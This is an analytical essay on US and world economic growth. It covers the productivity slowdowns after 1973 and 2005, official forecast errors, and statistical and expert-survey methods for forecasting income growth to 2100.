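Suppose a technology permanently adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, enough to leave income 80 percent higher after a century than it would otherwise have been. A comparison like Jones's would detect the change about one time in ten, and would find a significant change one time in twenty even if the technology had no effect. Detecting it four times out of five would take two periods of about 730 years each, or about 180 years each if growth were half as volatile.

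The missing break is therefore poor evidence that electricity and computing had small effects. The growth accounts and industry data are more informative, and they suggest contributions of roughly half a percentage point to one percentage point a year for long periods, and briefly more from IT. Even a much more powerful test would compare growth before and after a technology arrived, not growth with and without it. If the technology replaced a fading source of growth, the test could correctly find no change, even though growth would have fallen without the technology.

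Much larger effects would have been easy to see. Jones's comparison is evidence against a lasting increase of two percentage points or more. Given the historical variation in growth, a five-point increase in annual growth would probably have become statistically clear within about six years.

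## The productivity slowdowns after 1973 and 2005

A change in growth too small for a statistical test to detect can still cause a large forecast error. US output per hour grew 3.3 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.6 percent between 1973 and 1995. A forecaster in 1973 who expected the earlier rate to continue would have overestimated output per hour in 1995 by about 44 percent. By 2013 the error would have reached about 67 percent, even though growth recovered for part of that time.

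In his 2016 survey, Jones divides this growth among three sources, using figures for private business. "Workforce" includes changes in schooling and the entry of more women into paid work.

| Period | From TFP (points a year) | From workforce | From capital relative to output | Total growth of output per hour (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 3.3 |
| 1973–1990 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
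| 1990–1995 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 1995–2000 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 2007–2013 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

The whole slowdown after 1973 was in TFP, whose contribution fell by about 2.4 points. Growth of output per hour fell by less because the contribution of capital rose. Capital also rises relative to output when output slows and investment continues, so firms may not have been investing more than before.

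### Why incomes slowed less

Income per person grew 2.50 percent a year in 1950–1973 and 1.82 percent in 1973–1995. Projecting the earlier rate to 1995 gives an income only 16 percent too high. The slowdown was milder than the one in output per hour because of a change in how much Americans worked:

income per person = output per hour × hours worked per person

The growth rates of the two terms on the right roughly add up to the growth rate of income. Before 1973, output per hour grew 3.3 percent a year and income grew 2.5 percent, so hours per person must have fallen by about 0.8 percent a year. The same subtraction for 1973–1995 shows hours per person rising by about 0.2 percent a year, as women took paid jobs in large numbers and the baby boomers reached working age.

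This swing of one percentage point is probably an overestimate, because the figures for output per hour leave out government and some other activities in which measured productivity hardly grows. Businesses produce about 77 percent of GDP, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly release *Productivity and Costs* (2026). If productivity in the rest of the economy did not grow at all, the slowdown across the whole economy was about 1.3 points, and rising hours offset about 0.6 points of it.

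Rising employment can support income growth for only a generation or so, because the share of people with jobs cannot keep rising. After 2000 the effect reversed. *The new century brings remarkable downshift in per-capita GDP growth*, a commentary from the Washington think tank R Street, puts growth in income per person at 2.22 percent a year for 1950–2000 and 0.89 percent for the next fifteen years. In Jones's figures, growth in output per hour slowed much less, from an average of about 2.6 percent a year in 1948–2000 to 2.2 percent in 2000–2013. Most of the fall in income growth must therefore have come from fewer hours worked per person, as the population aged and the recession put millions out of work.

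### The choice of window

Projecting the 1950–1973 growth rate of income per person from 1973 to 2007 gives a figure about 21 percent too high. The 1900–1950 rate, which includes the Depression and both world wars, gives a figure only about 4 percent too high, and the 1870–1929 rate, which comes from the least reliable data, gives one 6 percent too low. A forecaster in 1973 would still have had good reasons to rely on the post-war years, because their statistics were better than any earlier ones and the period contained no depression or world war.

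The post-war boom was a far worse guide in Europe and Japan. The table uses growth rates of income per person from Angus Maddison's *The World Economy: A Millennial Perspective* (2001). The last two columns show the error in a forecast made in 1973 for 1998.

| Region | 1870–1913 (percent a year) | 1950–1973 | 1973–1998 | Error using the 1950–1973 rate | Error using the 1870–1913 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
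| Western Europe | 1.32 | 4.08 | 1.78 | 75 percent too high | 11 percent too low |
| Japan | 1.48 | 8.05 | 2.34 | 289 percent too high | 19 percent too low |

These countries were well behind the United States in 1950, and as they caught up they had less left to copy. For that reason their slowdown, unlike the American one, was predictable, though its timing was not.

Catching up doesn't explain what happened after 1995. In *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (2008), Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer find that growth in output per hour in fifteen European Union countries fell from 2.4 percent a year in 1973–1995 to 1.5 percent in 1995–2006. American growth rose from 1.2 to 2.3 percent over the same periods (these figures cover the whole economy, so they are lower than Jones's). Europe was still less productive than the United States and could buy the same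 computers, but its growth did not revive.

### The revival after 1995

American productivity growth recovered after 1995, just as economists had become used to the slow rate. Output per hour in business grew 3.0 percent a year in 1995–2000 and 2.7 percent a year in 2000–2007. A forecast made in 1995 using the 1973–1995 rate would have underestimated output per hour in 2007 by 13 percent.

Anyone who then expected the revival to last made the opposite mistake. If output per hour had kept growing at 2.8 percent a year, roughly its average for 1995–2007, it would now be about 21 percent higher than it is.

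The second slowdown began before the financial crisis, as John Fernald argued in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014). Jones cites him as dating the slowdown in TFP to 2003. The change doesn't show in Jones's average for 2000–2007 because that period includes years on both sides of the date. It is obvious in Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), which puts growth in output per hour at 2.8 percent a year for 1995–2004 and 1.3 percent for 2005–2015.

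### What official forecasters expected

In the early 1970s the president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the economy's capacity was growing by about 4 percent a year. It cut its estimates in 1977 and again in 1979, several years after the slowdown began. In *The Quest for Prosperity without Inflation* (2003), Athanasios Orphanides uses the figures officials had at the time to argue that this delay contributed to the decade's inflation, because policymakers thought the economy was far below its capacity and kept stimulating it.

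The Social Security trustees, who publish 75-year projections for the public pension system, assumed in the early 1970s that wages would grow about 2.25 percent a year faster than prices. They later lowered that figure considerably, and their 2024 report assumed growth in output per hour of 1.63 percent a year. The assumption matters because slower wage growth immediately reduces payroll tax revenue but doesn't reduce the pensions of people who have already retired, which rise with prices.

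*Long-Run Growth Uncertainty* (Kuang and Mitra, 2016) provides a more continuous record, with annual long-run growth forecasts from 1991 to 2014 by the CEA, a survey of professional forecasters, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress. The paper compares these forecasts with trend growth, estimated by drawing a smooth curve through the actual growth rates. All three sets of forecasts were too low in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The forecasters raised them only gradually, and lowered them just as gradually after growth had slowed, so the forecasts were then too high for years.

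The gap between forecast and trend had an autocorrelation of 0.96 for total output, so almost all of one year's gap was still there the next year. This number exaggerates how slowly forecasters learn, because the gap between a slow-moving forecast and a smooth curve will change slowly whatever the forecasters do. The curve also uses data from after the forecast was made, and it shows growth around the forecast year, whereas the CBO and professional forecasters were predicting the next ten years. A forecast made in 1999 could be below the curve for that year and still be too high for the following decade.

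Kuang and Mitra also found that long-run forecasts were higher when the economy was booming. The correlation between the CEA's forecasts and output relative to trend ranged from 0.52 to 0.76. A boom is a poor guide to growth over the next decade, so forecasters were probably mistaking part of it for a change in trend. In Kuang and Mitra's model, households make the same mistake. Optimism about long-run growth leads them to spend and invest more, which raises output and makes the optimism seem justified. With this feedback, productivity shocks can be 47 percent smaller and still produce business cycles of the usual size.

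The best-known forecast of the revival years came in January 2001, when CBO expected total output to grow about 3 percent a year and projected budget surpluses of $5.6 trillion for 2002–2011. Output grew about 1.7 percent a year between 2001 and 2011, and the government ran deficits of about $6 trillion. Slower productivity growth was only part of the reason. In *Changes in CBO's Baseline Projections Since January 2001* (2012), CBO attributed most of the budget difference to tax cuts and new spending, and somewhat over a quarter to technical errors and the economy, including the recession.

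Official forecasts still differ widely. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects that output will grow 3.0 percent a year over the eleven-year budget window. CBO (2026) projects that potential output, the amount the economy can produce without overheating, will grow 2.1 percent a year until 2030 and 1.8 percent from 2031 to 2036, or about 1.9 percent on average. Actual output has grown about 2 percent a year since 2007. CBO attributes the later slowdown to productivity, which CBO (2025) measures as potential output per member of the potential labour force. Its projection already includes faster productivity growth as more firms adopt generative AI.

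If CBO is right, output in 2036 will be about 11 percent lower than the White House expects. Federal revenue is roughly 17 percent of GDP, so revenue that year would fall short by about 2 percent of GDP. Over the whole period, the shortfall would total about 12 percent of one year's GDP, before interest on the extra debt.

The usual reviews of forecasting accuracy do not test such long projections well. CBO (2025) assesses CBO's forecasts from as early as 1976, but only over two-year and five-year periods. A forecast made in 1973 using the earlier growth rate would have overstated productivity by about 9 percent after five years, and most of the eventual error would have built up after that.

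### Explanations for the slowdown after 1973

Expensive oil can explain why productivity growth fell in the 1970s but not, on its own, why it was still slow in the early 1990s. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months of the 1973 break. William Nordhaus's *Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown* (2004) examined the slowdown industry by industry and found it mainly in those that used the most energy and were hit hardest by the oil shocks, such as pipelines and electric utilities. But oil prices collapsed in 1986, and productivity growth did not recover for another nine years.

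Another view is that the post-war boom was the exception and the slowdown was a return to normal. During the boom, American firms were putting into use a backlog of inventions from the 1930s and 1940s, and the government was building the interstate highways. *Roads to Prosperity?* (Fernald, 1999) found that industries with many vehicles gained the most while the highway network was growing and slowed the most when it was finished, as would be expected if roads had raised productivity. A country can build its first highway network only once, so growth from this source had to end.

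The long income record gives this view some support. Income per person grew 2.50 percent a year in 1950–1973, well above the 1870–1973 average of 2.06 percent, and the 1.82 percent growth that followed was closer to that average. The view explains the timing less well, because a backlog should run down gradually and the drop was sudden. Philippon's additive model has the same problem, since it also predicts a gradual slowdown.

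Jones's accounts count against two other explanations. The entry of millions of young and inexperienced workers should have reduced the workforce's contribution, but it was 0.3 points both before 1973 and between 1973 and 1990. A shortage of capital should have reduced capital's contribution, but it rose. Research doesn't easily explain the slowdown either, since the number of researchers kept growing. In his survey, Jones concludes that economists have not convincingly established the cause.

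### Explanations for the second slowdown

Productivity growth slowed before the 2008 financial crisis, so Fernald rejects the crisis as the original cause, although the cuts in investment and lending that came with it could help explain weak growth in the 2010s. He also finds that differences between states and industries do not fit the idea that the housing and finance bubble had distorted the earlier figures. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that produced IT or used it intensively. He concludes that IT had produced nearly a decade of exceptional productivity growth, and that the trend then returned to roughly its 1973–1995 pace.

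Fernald's timing argument is strong against the crisis as the sole cause, but the crisis could still have made the slowdown worse. Growth in output per hour averaged only 1.5 percent a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, and the economy was expanding for most of that period. A slump in demand alone should not have held productivity down for so long, but lasting damage from lost investment and research might have.

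*Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, offers a broader version of the IT explanation. Its long-wave theory is that a general-purpose technology brings 20 to 30 years of strong growth once it becomes cheap and good enough, and growth then slows until the next one is ready. The years 1948–1973 fit this pattern, but the IT boom lasted only about a decade. A theory that allows waves of any length could accommodate both periods, but it wouldn't help predict when the next wave will begin or end.

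R Street lists other possible causes, including financial crises, regulation, an ageing population and lower participation in the labour force. The last two can explain slow growth in income per person, but having fewer workers does not by itself reduce output per hour. R Street admits that nobody knows the cause, and predicts that growth will recover. It notes that economists also forecast stagnation in the 1940s, just before the post-war boom. This is a fair warning against projecting slow periods forward, which has failed as badly as projecting fast ones, but one wrong forecast of stagnation is not evidence that the next will be wrong.

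### Whether the slowdowns are real

Statisticians may have missed some of the growth. *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* (1994), by the Harvard economist Zvi Griliches, gives the classic argument for this explanation of the first slowdown. Output is fairly easy to measure in farming, mining, manufacturing, transport and utilities, but these industries' share of the economy fell from about half in 1947 to less than a third in 1990. The rest of the economy includes industries such as banking and law, where nobody has a good measure of output.

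The shift toward sectors that are hard to measure is too small to explain much of the slowdown. If official figures miss one percentage point of productivity growth a year in those sectors and nothing elsewhere, moving a fifth of the economy into them lowers measured growth by 0.2 points, compared with an actual slowdown of 1.7. The shift also took more than forty years, while productivity growth slowed within a few. Measurement could explain the break only if the errors within these sectors had grown suddenly around 1973 and shrunk again around 1995.

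After 2004, the argument that official figures missed growth centered on smartphones, search engines and social media, which improved greatly and were often free to users. David Byrne, Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested this argument in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). They agree that official price indices understate improvements in IT equipment. But the indices also understated them before 2004, and those errors hid more growth because the United States produced more of the equipment at home. Correcting the figures therefore makes the slowdown in output per hour larger.

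They also point out that many gains from free services fall outside GDP by definition. A person who finds a restaurant more quickly is better off, but businesses are not producing more per hour. Such gains bear on whether living standards have stagnated, but they do not show that business productivity growth has been understated.

Syverson doubts that mismeasurement explains the slowdown after 2005. If productivity growth had not slowed, American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher. Estimates of the value people get from internet services fall far short of that. If the missing output came from IT industries, they would have had to grow several times as fast as the official figures show. Productivity growth also slowed in dozens of countries, and it did not slow more in those that produce or use more IT.

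He also checks the income side of the national accounts. If companies paid staff to create products and then gave them away, the staff's wages would count as income even though the products had no price, and total income would exceed total output. Measured income did exceed output after 2004, but the gap had opened before the slowdown and came from unusually high profits, not wages. These findings leave room for some measurement error but make it an unlikely explanation for most of the second slowdown.

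### The latest figures

Output per hour has been growing faster again. In nonfarm businesses, it grew 2.2 percent a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, and 2.1 percent over the last four quarters of that period, according to BLS figures reported in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) also gives the four-quarter figure.

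The improvement on the 2007–2019 rate is 0.7 percentage points, half as large as the one in 1995, when growth rose from 1.6 to 3.0 percent. It has lasted almost seven years, which is long enough to take seriously, but the estimated growth rate changes with each revision. BLS (2026) raised it from 2.0 to 2.2 percent in March, mostly because Americans had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than first estimated, and by August it was 2.1 percent.

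Single quarters are much less informative. Business productivity growth swung from −1.0 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 5.2 percent in the third, and the headline 3.6 percent is an annual rate for July to September alone. That figure also predates the upward revision of total output in late November. If the revision was all in nonfarm business, it would raise the quarter's rate by about 1.2 percentage points and the average since 2019 by less than 0.05. A separate income-side estimate supports the higher output figure, with real income growing at an annual rate of 4.4 percent and real output at 4.3 percent in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

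BLS describes productivity growth since 2019 as about equal to its long-term rate of 2.1 percent, but the slow years have lowered that long-term rate. ITIF puts growth at 2.3 percent for 1947–2007, and output per hour is now about 10 percent below the level it would have reached at that rate.

Income per person was $71,771 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Multpl's *US Real GDP Per Capita*. The site labels its figures as 2012 dollars, but they are probably in 2017 dollars, because its figure for 1933 almost matches the official one in 2017 dollars. A line through income in 1870 and 1973, extended to the same quarter, gives about $86,100, and a line through 1870 and 2007 gives about $81,900. Actual income was 17 percent below the first line and 12 percent below the second.

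Income per person grew by an average of 1.8 percent a year in 2019–2025, too slowly to narrow either gap, because both lines rise by slightly more than 2 percent a year. Growth was faster in the year to the first quarter of 2026, at 2.3 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Returning to the lower line by 2050 would take growth of about 2.6 percent a year, a little faster than in any of the periods Jones lists since 1870.

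## Century-long forecasts from statistical models

Growth has slowed twice and revived once in fifty years, so a single growth rate is a poor forecast for 2100. A prediction interval, a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, is more useful. Budget offices use such ranges to judge whether pension funds will last 75 years. Climate economists look further ahead, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries and the damage it does depends partly on how rich people will be.

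### One century, one observation

US data since 1870 cover about a century and a half, so they provide only one independent observation of average growth over a hundred years. One observation is not enough to estimate how much such averages vary. Moving the hundred-year window forward one year at a time gives 56 averages, but neighbouring windows share 99 years of data.

Yearly data help only if growth behaves the same way throughout. Suppose growth varies around a fixed average, and a good or bad year has no lasting effect on later growth. After T years of data, a forecast of average growth over the next h years has a standard error of

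σ × √(1/T + 1/h)

Here σ measures the yearly swings in growth that do not cancel out within a few years. The term 1/T comes from uncertainty about the true average, and 1/h comes from chance variation in future growth. With the post-war American σ of about 2.6 percentage points, a forecast of average growth over the next century based on 68 years of data would be correct to within about 0.4 points two times out of three.

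That precision disappears if the underlying growth rate drifts. Growth in the 1950s is then weak evidence about the rate in the 2080s, and adding older data helps much less than the formula implies.

The size of the swings can change too. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, imagine an economist in 1946 who applies the formula to growth since 1901. The Depression and the wars had made growth so volatile that σ was 8.5 points. The 67 percent interval for average growth in 1947–1992 would have run from 0.1 to 3.7 percent a year. Actual growth was 2.1 percent. With the σ of the post-war decades, the interval would have been 1.3 to 2.4 percent. The 1946 interval looks too wide in hindsight, but many forecasters at the time expected the growth patterns of the 1930s to return.

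### The low-frequency method

Müller and Watson's method allows the growth rate to drift without requiring the forecaster to know how much. It starts by discarding everything except the slow movements in growth. From T past growth rates x(t), they calculate the ordinary average and twelve weighted averages:

X(j) = (1/T) × Σ √2 × cos(jπ(t − ½)/T) × x(t), for j = 1 to 12

X(1) is positive if growth was faster in the first half of the record than in the second. X(2) compares the two ends of the record with the middle, and higher values of j capture shorter waves. Each wave is 2T/j years long, so with data for 1947–2014 the waves range from 136 years down to about 11. The method reduces about 270 quarterly growth rates to thirteen numbers.

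Keeping only the averages loses little useful information, because booms and recessions are a poor guide to growth over generations, and a model fitted to them can get slow changes in growth wrong. The averages also follow a bell curve quite closely even if quarterly growth does not, which makes the later calculations manageable.

A parameter d then allows for different degrees of persistence by setting the strength of the slow waves in growth. At low frequencies λ, the variance is proportional to λ^(−2d). If d is 0, growth has a fixed average and shocks shift the level of income permanently. If d is 1, the growth rate itself follows a random walk and has no normal level to return to. If d is negative, income tends to move partway back towards its old trend line after a shock.

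Müller and Watson treat all values of d from −0.4 to 1 as equally likely before seeing the data. For post-war US income per person, values between −0.4 and 0.2 all fit reasonably well, while values above 0.6 make the data roughly 20 times less probable than a value of 0 does. So the slow movements are good evidence against a growth rate that wanders freely, but they can't show whether income returns to its trend line.

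Each value of d gives a different forecast. At −0.4, the forecast for the 25 years after 2014 is above the historical average, because income has to recover part of its shortfall since 2007. Positive values give a lower forecast, because the slow growth after 2007 partly persists. Müller and Watson weight these forecasts by how well each d fits the data, combine them into one distribution, and use it to calculate an interval.

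This basic interval has the stated coverage only on average across the values of d. For some values, a 90 percent interval contains the outcome only 81 percent of the time. Müller and Watson therefore widen it until it reaches 90 percent coverage for every process in a broader family. That family includes growth rates that look stable from year to year but have a slowly drifting average, which is the hardest kind of drift to detect.

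The table gives their 90 percent intervals for average growth in US income per person after 2014.

| Years ahead | Post-war data, basic (percent a year) | Post-war data, widened | Data from 1901, basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.3 to 3.7 | −1.4 to 6.2 |
| 25 | 0.7 to 3.0 | −0.3 to 3.0 | −0.1 to 4.3 |
| 50 | 0.8 to 2.8 | −0.6 to 2.9 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| 75 | 0.9 to 2.7 | −0.9 to 3.2 | 0.7 to 3.3 |

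The basic intervals narrow at longer horizons because good and bad decades partly cancel. The widened intervals allow that the weak growth after 2007 may have been the start of a long slow period, so their lower end keeps falling. Over 75 years, income would double at the low end of the basic post-war interval and grow sevenfold at the high end. In the widened interval, it would halve at the low end and grow almost elevenfold at the high end.

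CBO published an 80 percent interval for growth over the 75 years from 2004 that roughly matches Müller and Watson's basic interval of 1.3 to 2.5 percent. They consider the match partly luck. CBO treated the average and volatility of growth as known, which made its interval too narrow. It also ignored any tendency of income to return to trend, which made the interval too wide, and the two errors happened to cancel.

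Diebold (2014), in *Discussion of Mueller and Watson*, lists two main advances in the method: mistakes about short-run movements no longer affect the forecast, and uncertainty about the long-run parameters now counts. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested the accuracy of the forecast intervals on about 150 years of data from up to 18 countries. They made a first forecast from 48 years of data, moved forward a year, made another, and counted how often the outcome fell inside a 68 percent interval.

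For income growth and five other kinds of series without strong drift, the basic intervals contained the outcome a median of 73 percent of the time at ten years, 67 percent at 25 years and 58 percent at 50 years. At 50 years, the middle half of the series ranged from 32 to 81 percent, and none of the six methods tested was well calibrated. A much simpler model, in which each year's growth depends only on the previous year's, did about as well at every horizon.

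The 50-year result is weak evidence in either direction, because the data contain only two separate 50-year forecast periods for each country. Lunsford and West did not test 90 or 95 percent intervals, because outcomes in the tails are too rare for a record of this length.

### A model of 113 countries

Other countries provide more data. *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) fits a single model to income per person in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. A journal published a later version as *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022). The countries contain 97 percent of the world's people, but only 36 to 52 of them have data for the years before 1950. Like the earlier method, the model uses only slow movements, in this case those lasting about 15 years or more.

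It splits the logarithm of income in country i into two parts:

log y_i(t) = f(t) + c_i(t)

The common factor f is the frontier. For past years, the model keeps it very close to the average of the countries now in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Each country's gap, c_i, is its distance above or below the frontier.

The frontier grows according to

f(t) − f(t−1) = m(t) + v(t)

m(t) = μ + ρ × (m(t−1) − μ) + e(t)

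Here v is the part of growth that varies from year to year without lasting effects on later growth. The underlying growth rate m moves slowly around a long-run average μ, e is the shock that moves m, and ρ is the share of m's distance from μ that remains after a year. Müller and colleagues assume that half of that distance disappears in 50 to 150 years, so a slowdown at the frontier can last for generations but eventually fades.

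A country's gap follows

c_i(t) = κ + λ_i × g(t) + u_i(t)

The constant κ is the average gap, g is a factor shared by the country's group, λ_i measures how strongly the country follows its group, and u_i is specific to the country. Groups can also share a factor with other groups. Both the shared and the country-specific movements combine a faster and a slower component, each with a half-life between 25 and 800 years.

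The model sorts countries into groups by how their gaps have moved, with no country assigned in advance. The groups are mostly familiar: two sets of fast-growing Asian economies, the former Soviet bloc, ten European countries and the countries of Anglo-Saxon origin. A large set of poorer countries in Africa and Latin America also moves together.

Gaps close slowly. The median half-life is 233 years across all countries, 413 for the United States and 70 for Liberia, the lowest. If a gap closed steadily with a half-life of 233 years, about three quarters of it would remain after a century. Countries move towards an income level that is about 53 percent of the frontier's.

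### What the other countries add

Fitting the same model to one country at a time shows the benefit of pooling. The intervals are usually wider, and some of the central forecasts are absurd. South Korea's income per person would be more than six times that of the United States in a hundred years, while the Central African Republic would keep getting poorer. Data from Korea alone give no basis for forecasting that its catch-up growth will end.

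The pooled model uses every country's history to estimate how fast any one country's gap with the frontier closes. In its forecasts, China's growth slows to the frontier rate, and Singapore, already rich, grows only 1.4 percent a year over the next century. This agrees with Pritchett and Summers's finding that unusually fast growth rarely lasts.

Pooling adds much less information about the frontier, f. Data from other countries show how economies move relative to f, but all countries share the same f, and the model has only 118 years of data from which to estimate it. The United States is close to the frontier and its gap moves slowly, so most of the uncertainty about its future income comes from uncertainty about f, which pooling reduces least.

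### Income in 2100

The table gives the model's 67 percent intervals for growth after 2017. There is about a one-in-six chance that growth will be below the interval, and the same chance that it will be above. For the United States, the table uses the median for the Anglo-Saxon group, whose intervals almost match the American ones. The last column applies the hundred-year rates to 2025–2100.

| Region | Median growth (percent a year) | 50-year interval | 100-year interval | Income per person in 2100 (2025 = 1) |
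|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 | 4.5 (2.2 to 8.9) |
| Frontier | 1.9 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 4.0 (2.0 to 7.5) |
| United States | 1.7 | 0.6 to 2.7 | 0.7 to 2.6 | 3.6 (1.7 to 6.9) |

At these rates, American income per person would reach about $250,000 in 2100 (in 2017 dollars), with an interval from $118,000 to $478,000. In the central forecast, the world grows faster than the United States because poorer countries catch up a little.

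The outcome has a one-in-three chance of falling outside even these wide ranges. For a typical country, the 90 percent interval for average growth over 50 years is about five percentage points wide.

The American interval is also wide enough to contain both century-long forecasts based on Philippon's estimates, about 1.8 percent a year for the exponential model and 1.0 percent for the additive one.

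Across countries, the 67 percent interval for average growth narrows from a mean width of 2.7 percentage points over 50 years to 2.2 over 100. Averaging over a longer period smooths out more of the ordinary shocks, which outweighs the extra time for the underlying rate to drift. The level of income still becomes less certain, because errors compound for longer. After 50 years, income at the top of a 2.7-point range of growth rates is about four times income at the bottom. After 100 years, the ratio for a 2.2-point range is about nine.

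### How much the frontier drifts

The width of these intervals depends heavily on how far the frontier's underlying growth rate typically strays from its long-run average. Müller and colleagues start by assuming that this deviation is between 0.1 and 2 percentage points, with an average of about 1. Their 118 years of data on 113 countries contain so little information about it that their estimate hardly changes.

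Changing the assumption changes the forecast. The table gives the results for frontier growth over 100 years.

| Assumed drift | Median (percent a year) | 67 percent interval | Income after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the standard assumption | 1.97 | 1.34 to 2.64 | 3.8 to 14 |
| Standard | 1.87 | 0.92 to 2.72 | 2.5 to 15 |
| One and a half times | 1.75 | 0.53 to 2.88 | 1.7 to 17 |

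Assuming more drift widens the forecast interval and also lowers the median. The median falls because OECD growth was slow in the last 25 years of the data, and a model with larger assumed drifts carries more of that slowdown into the forecast.

Müller and colleagues see an advantage in reducing the question of how 113 countries will grow over a century to a judgement about one parameter, which others can replace with their own. That is a fair defence, but it also means that the width of the forecast interval largely reflects a judgement about how variable growth can be. The standard assumption is reasonable, since a range of one percentage point either side of average OECD growth covers the 25-year averages seen since 1900, but it gives no weight to growth rates far outside historical experience.

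Müller and colleagues also tested the model by forecasting from data that ended in 1977, 1987 and 1997. Actual frontier growth was below the median forecast in all six comparisons, between the 20th and 41st percentiles. The periods overlap, so this is not strong evidence of bias. The forecasts from 1977, soon after the post-war boom, were clearly too optimistic about individual countries relative to the frontier. Twenty years later, 57 percent of countries were in the bottom quarter of their predicted range, where 25 percent should have been. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did much better.

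### Growth of 5 or 10 percent

World income per person would rise about 130-fold in a century at 5 percent a year and nearly 14,000-fold at 10 percent. The published percentiles allow a rough estimate of the model's probability of such growth. In the hundred-year forecast for the world, the 84th percentile is 0.92 points above the median. The probability of growth far above the 84th percentile depends on how quickly the tail of the distribution thins.

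| Average growth over 100 years | Probability with a normal tail | Probability with a fatter tail (Student t, 12 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 percent | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 340 |
| Above 10 percent | 1 in 260 million billion | 1 in 1.6 million |

Both curves fit the middle of the forecast equally well. At 5 percent they differ by only a factor of four, so "well under 1 percent" is a fair summary of the model. At 10 percent they differ by a factor of more than 100 billion, and the figure depends on which curve is chosen, because no data on economic growth could show which is closer to the truth.

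An average over a century also does not show when growth happens. If income grew 2 percent a year for seventy years and then 10 percent a year for thirty, the average would be 4.3 percent. The same two curves imply a roughly 1 percent chance of an average at least that high and a 2 to 3 percent chance of no growth at all over the century. Rennert (2021) compares the model with a survey of experts and describes growth above 4 percent or near zero as highly unlikely but possible in both. A later project that used the model trimmed the model's most extreme paths.

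These probabilities depend on the next century working like the last one. Müller and colleagues treat the process behind growth since 1900 as a useful starting point for projecting the next hundred years. Their model allows the frontier growth rate to drift in small steps while pulling it back towards the long-run average, but it has no mechanism for a sudden and lasting jump. Müller and Watson acknowledge the same limit in their earlier method, which assumes that no single shock has a large effect on the long-run average. They warn that breaks of arbitrary size after the data end can undermine any attempt at prediction.

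The absence of a jump in growth since 1900 is weaker evidence against a future jump than the model's tiny tail probabilities imply. Suppose that frontier growth jumps to a much higher rate at random, once every 500 years on average. A 118-year record would then contain no jump 79 percent of the time, so it would be hard to tell from the data whether jumps ever happen. Yet the chance of a jump in the next hundred years would be 18 percent, many times the model's probability of growth above 5 percent.

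Nothing in the data supports the figure of 500 years either. A forecaster who wants a probability for 5 or 10 percent growth has to get it from a longer stretch of history or from an argument about what could cause such a jump.

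## Century-long forecasts from expert surveys

Economists, unlike statistical models, can consider causes of growth that have no precedent in the data. Expert elicitation uses that judgement in a structured survey that asks specialists for probabilities or quantiles, not single numbers. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies recommended combining such surveys with statistical models for projections over centuries, because it doubted that historical data alone could show how much growth might vary.

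### From quantiles to a distribution

A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. An expert whose 10th percentile for average growth to 2100 is 0.5 percent a year thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that growth will be slower. A few such answers are enough to fit a probability curve over all possible growth rates.

In 1995, William Nordhaus sent seven economists a survey asking for century-long growth forecasts, but he never published it. Christensen (2013), in *Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth*, reports that the median answers averaged 2.2 percent a year and the lower and upper quartiles averaged 1.3 and 3.1 percent. One lesson was that experts may prefer to think in growth rates rather than income levels.

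Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and Nordhaus published a larger survey in 2018. They asked the 16 experts who took part for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average growth in income per person over 2010–2050 and 2010–2100, for the world, the United States, China, and high-, middle- and low-income countries. They also gave the experts charts of annual growth from 1900 to 2000 and asked them to rate their own expertise.

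The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) gives bell curves fitted to the first eleven experts' answers. The most confident expert's curve has a mean of 2.34 percent annual growth and a standard deviation of 0.17 points. The most pessimistic expert's curve has a mean of 0.60 percent and a standard deviation of 2.16 points, which implies a 39 percent chance that income will be lower in 2100 than in 2010. The most optimistic expert expected growth of 4.3 percent a year.

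The project combined these views by averaging each percentile across the experts and fitting one bell curve to the five averages. The curve had a mean of 2.29 percent and a standard deviation of 1.15 percentage points. This method treats the experts' answers as independent estimates of the same distribution, so their disagreements mostly cancel out instead of widening it.

Another method is to average the probabilities, as if picking an expert at random and then drawing a growth rate from that expert's curve. The variance of the combined forecast is then

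average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

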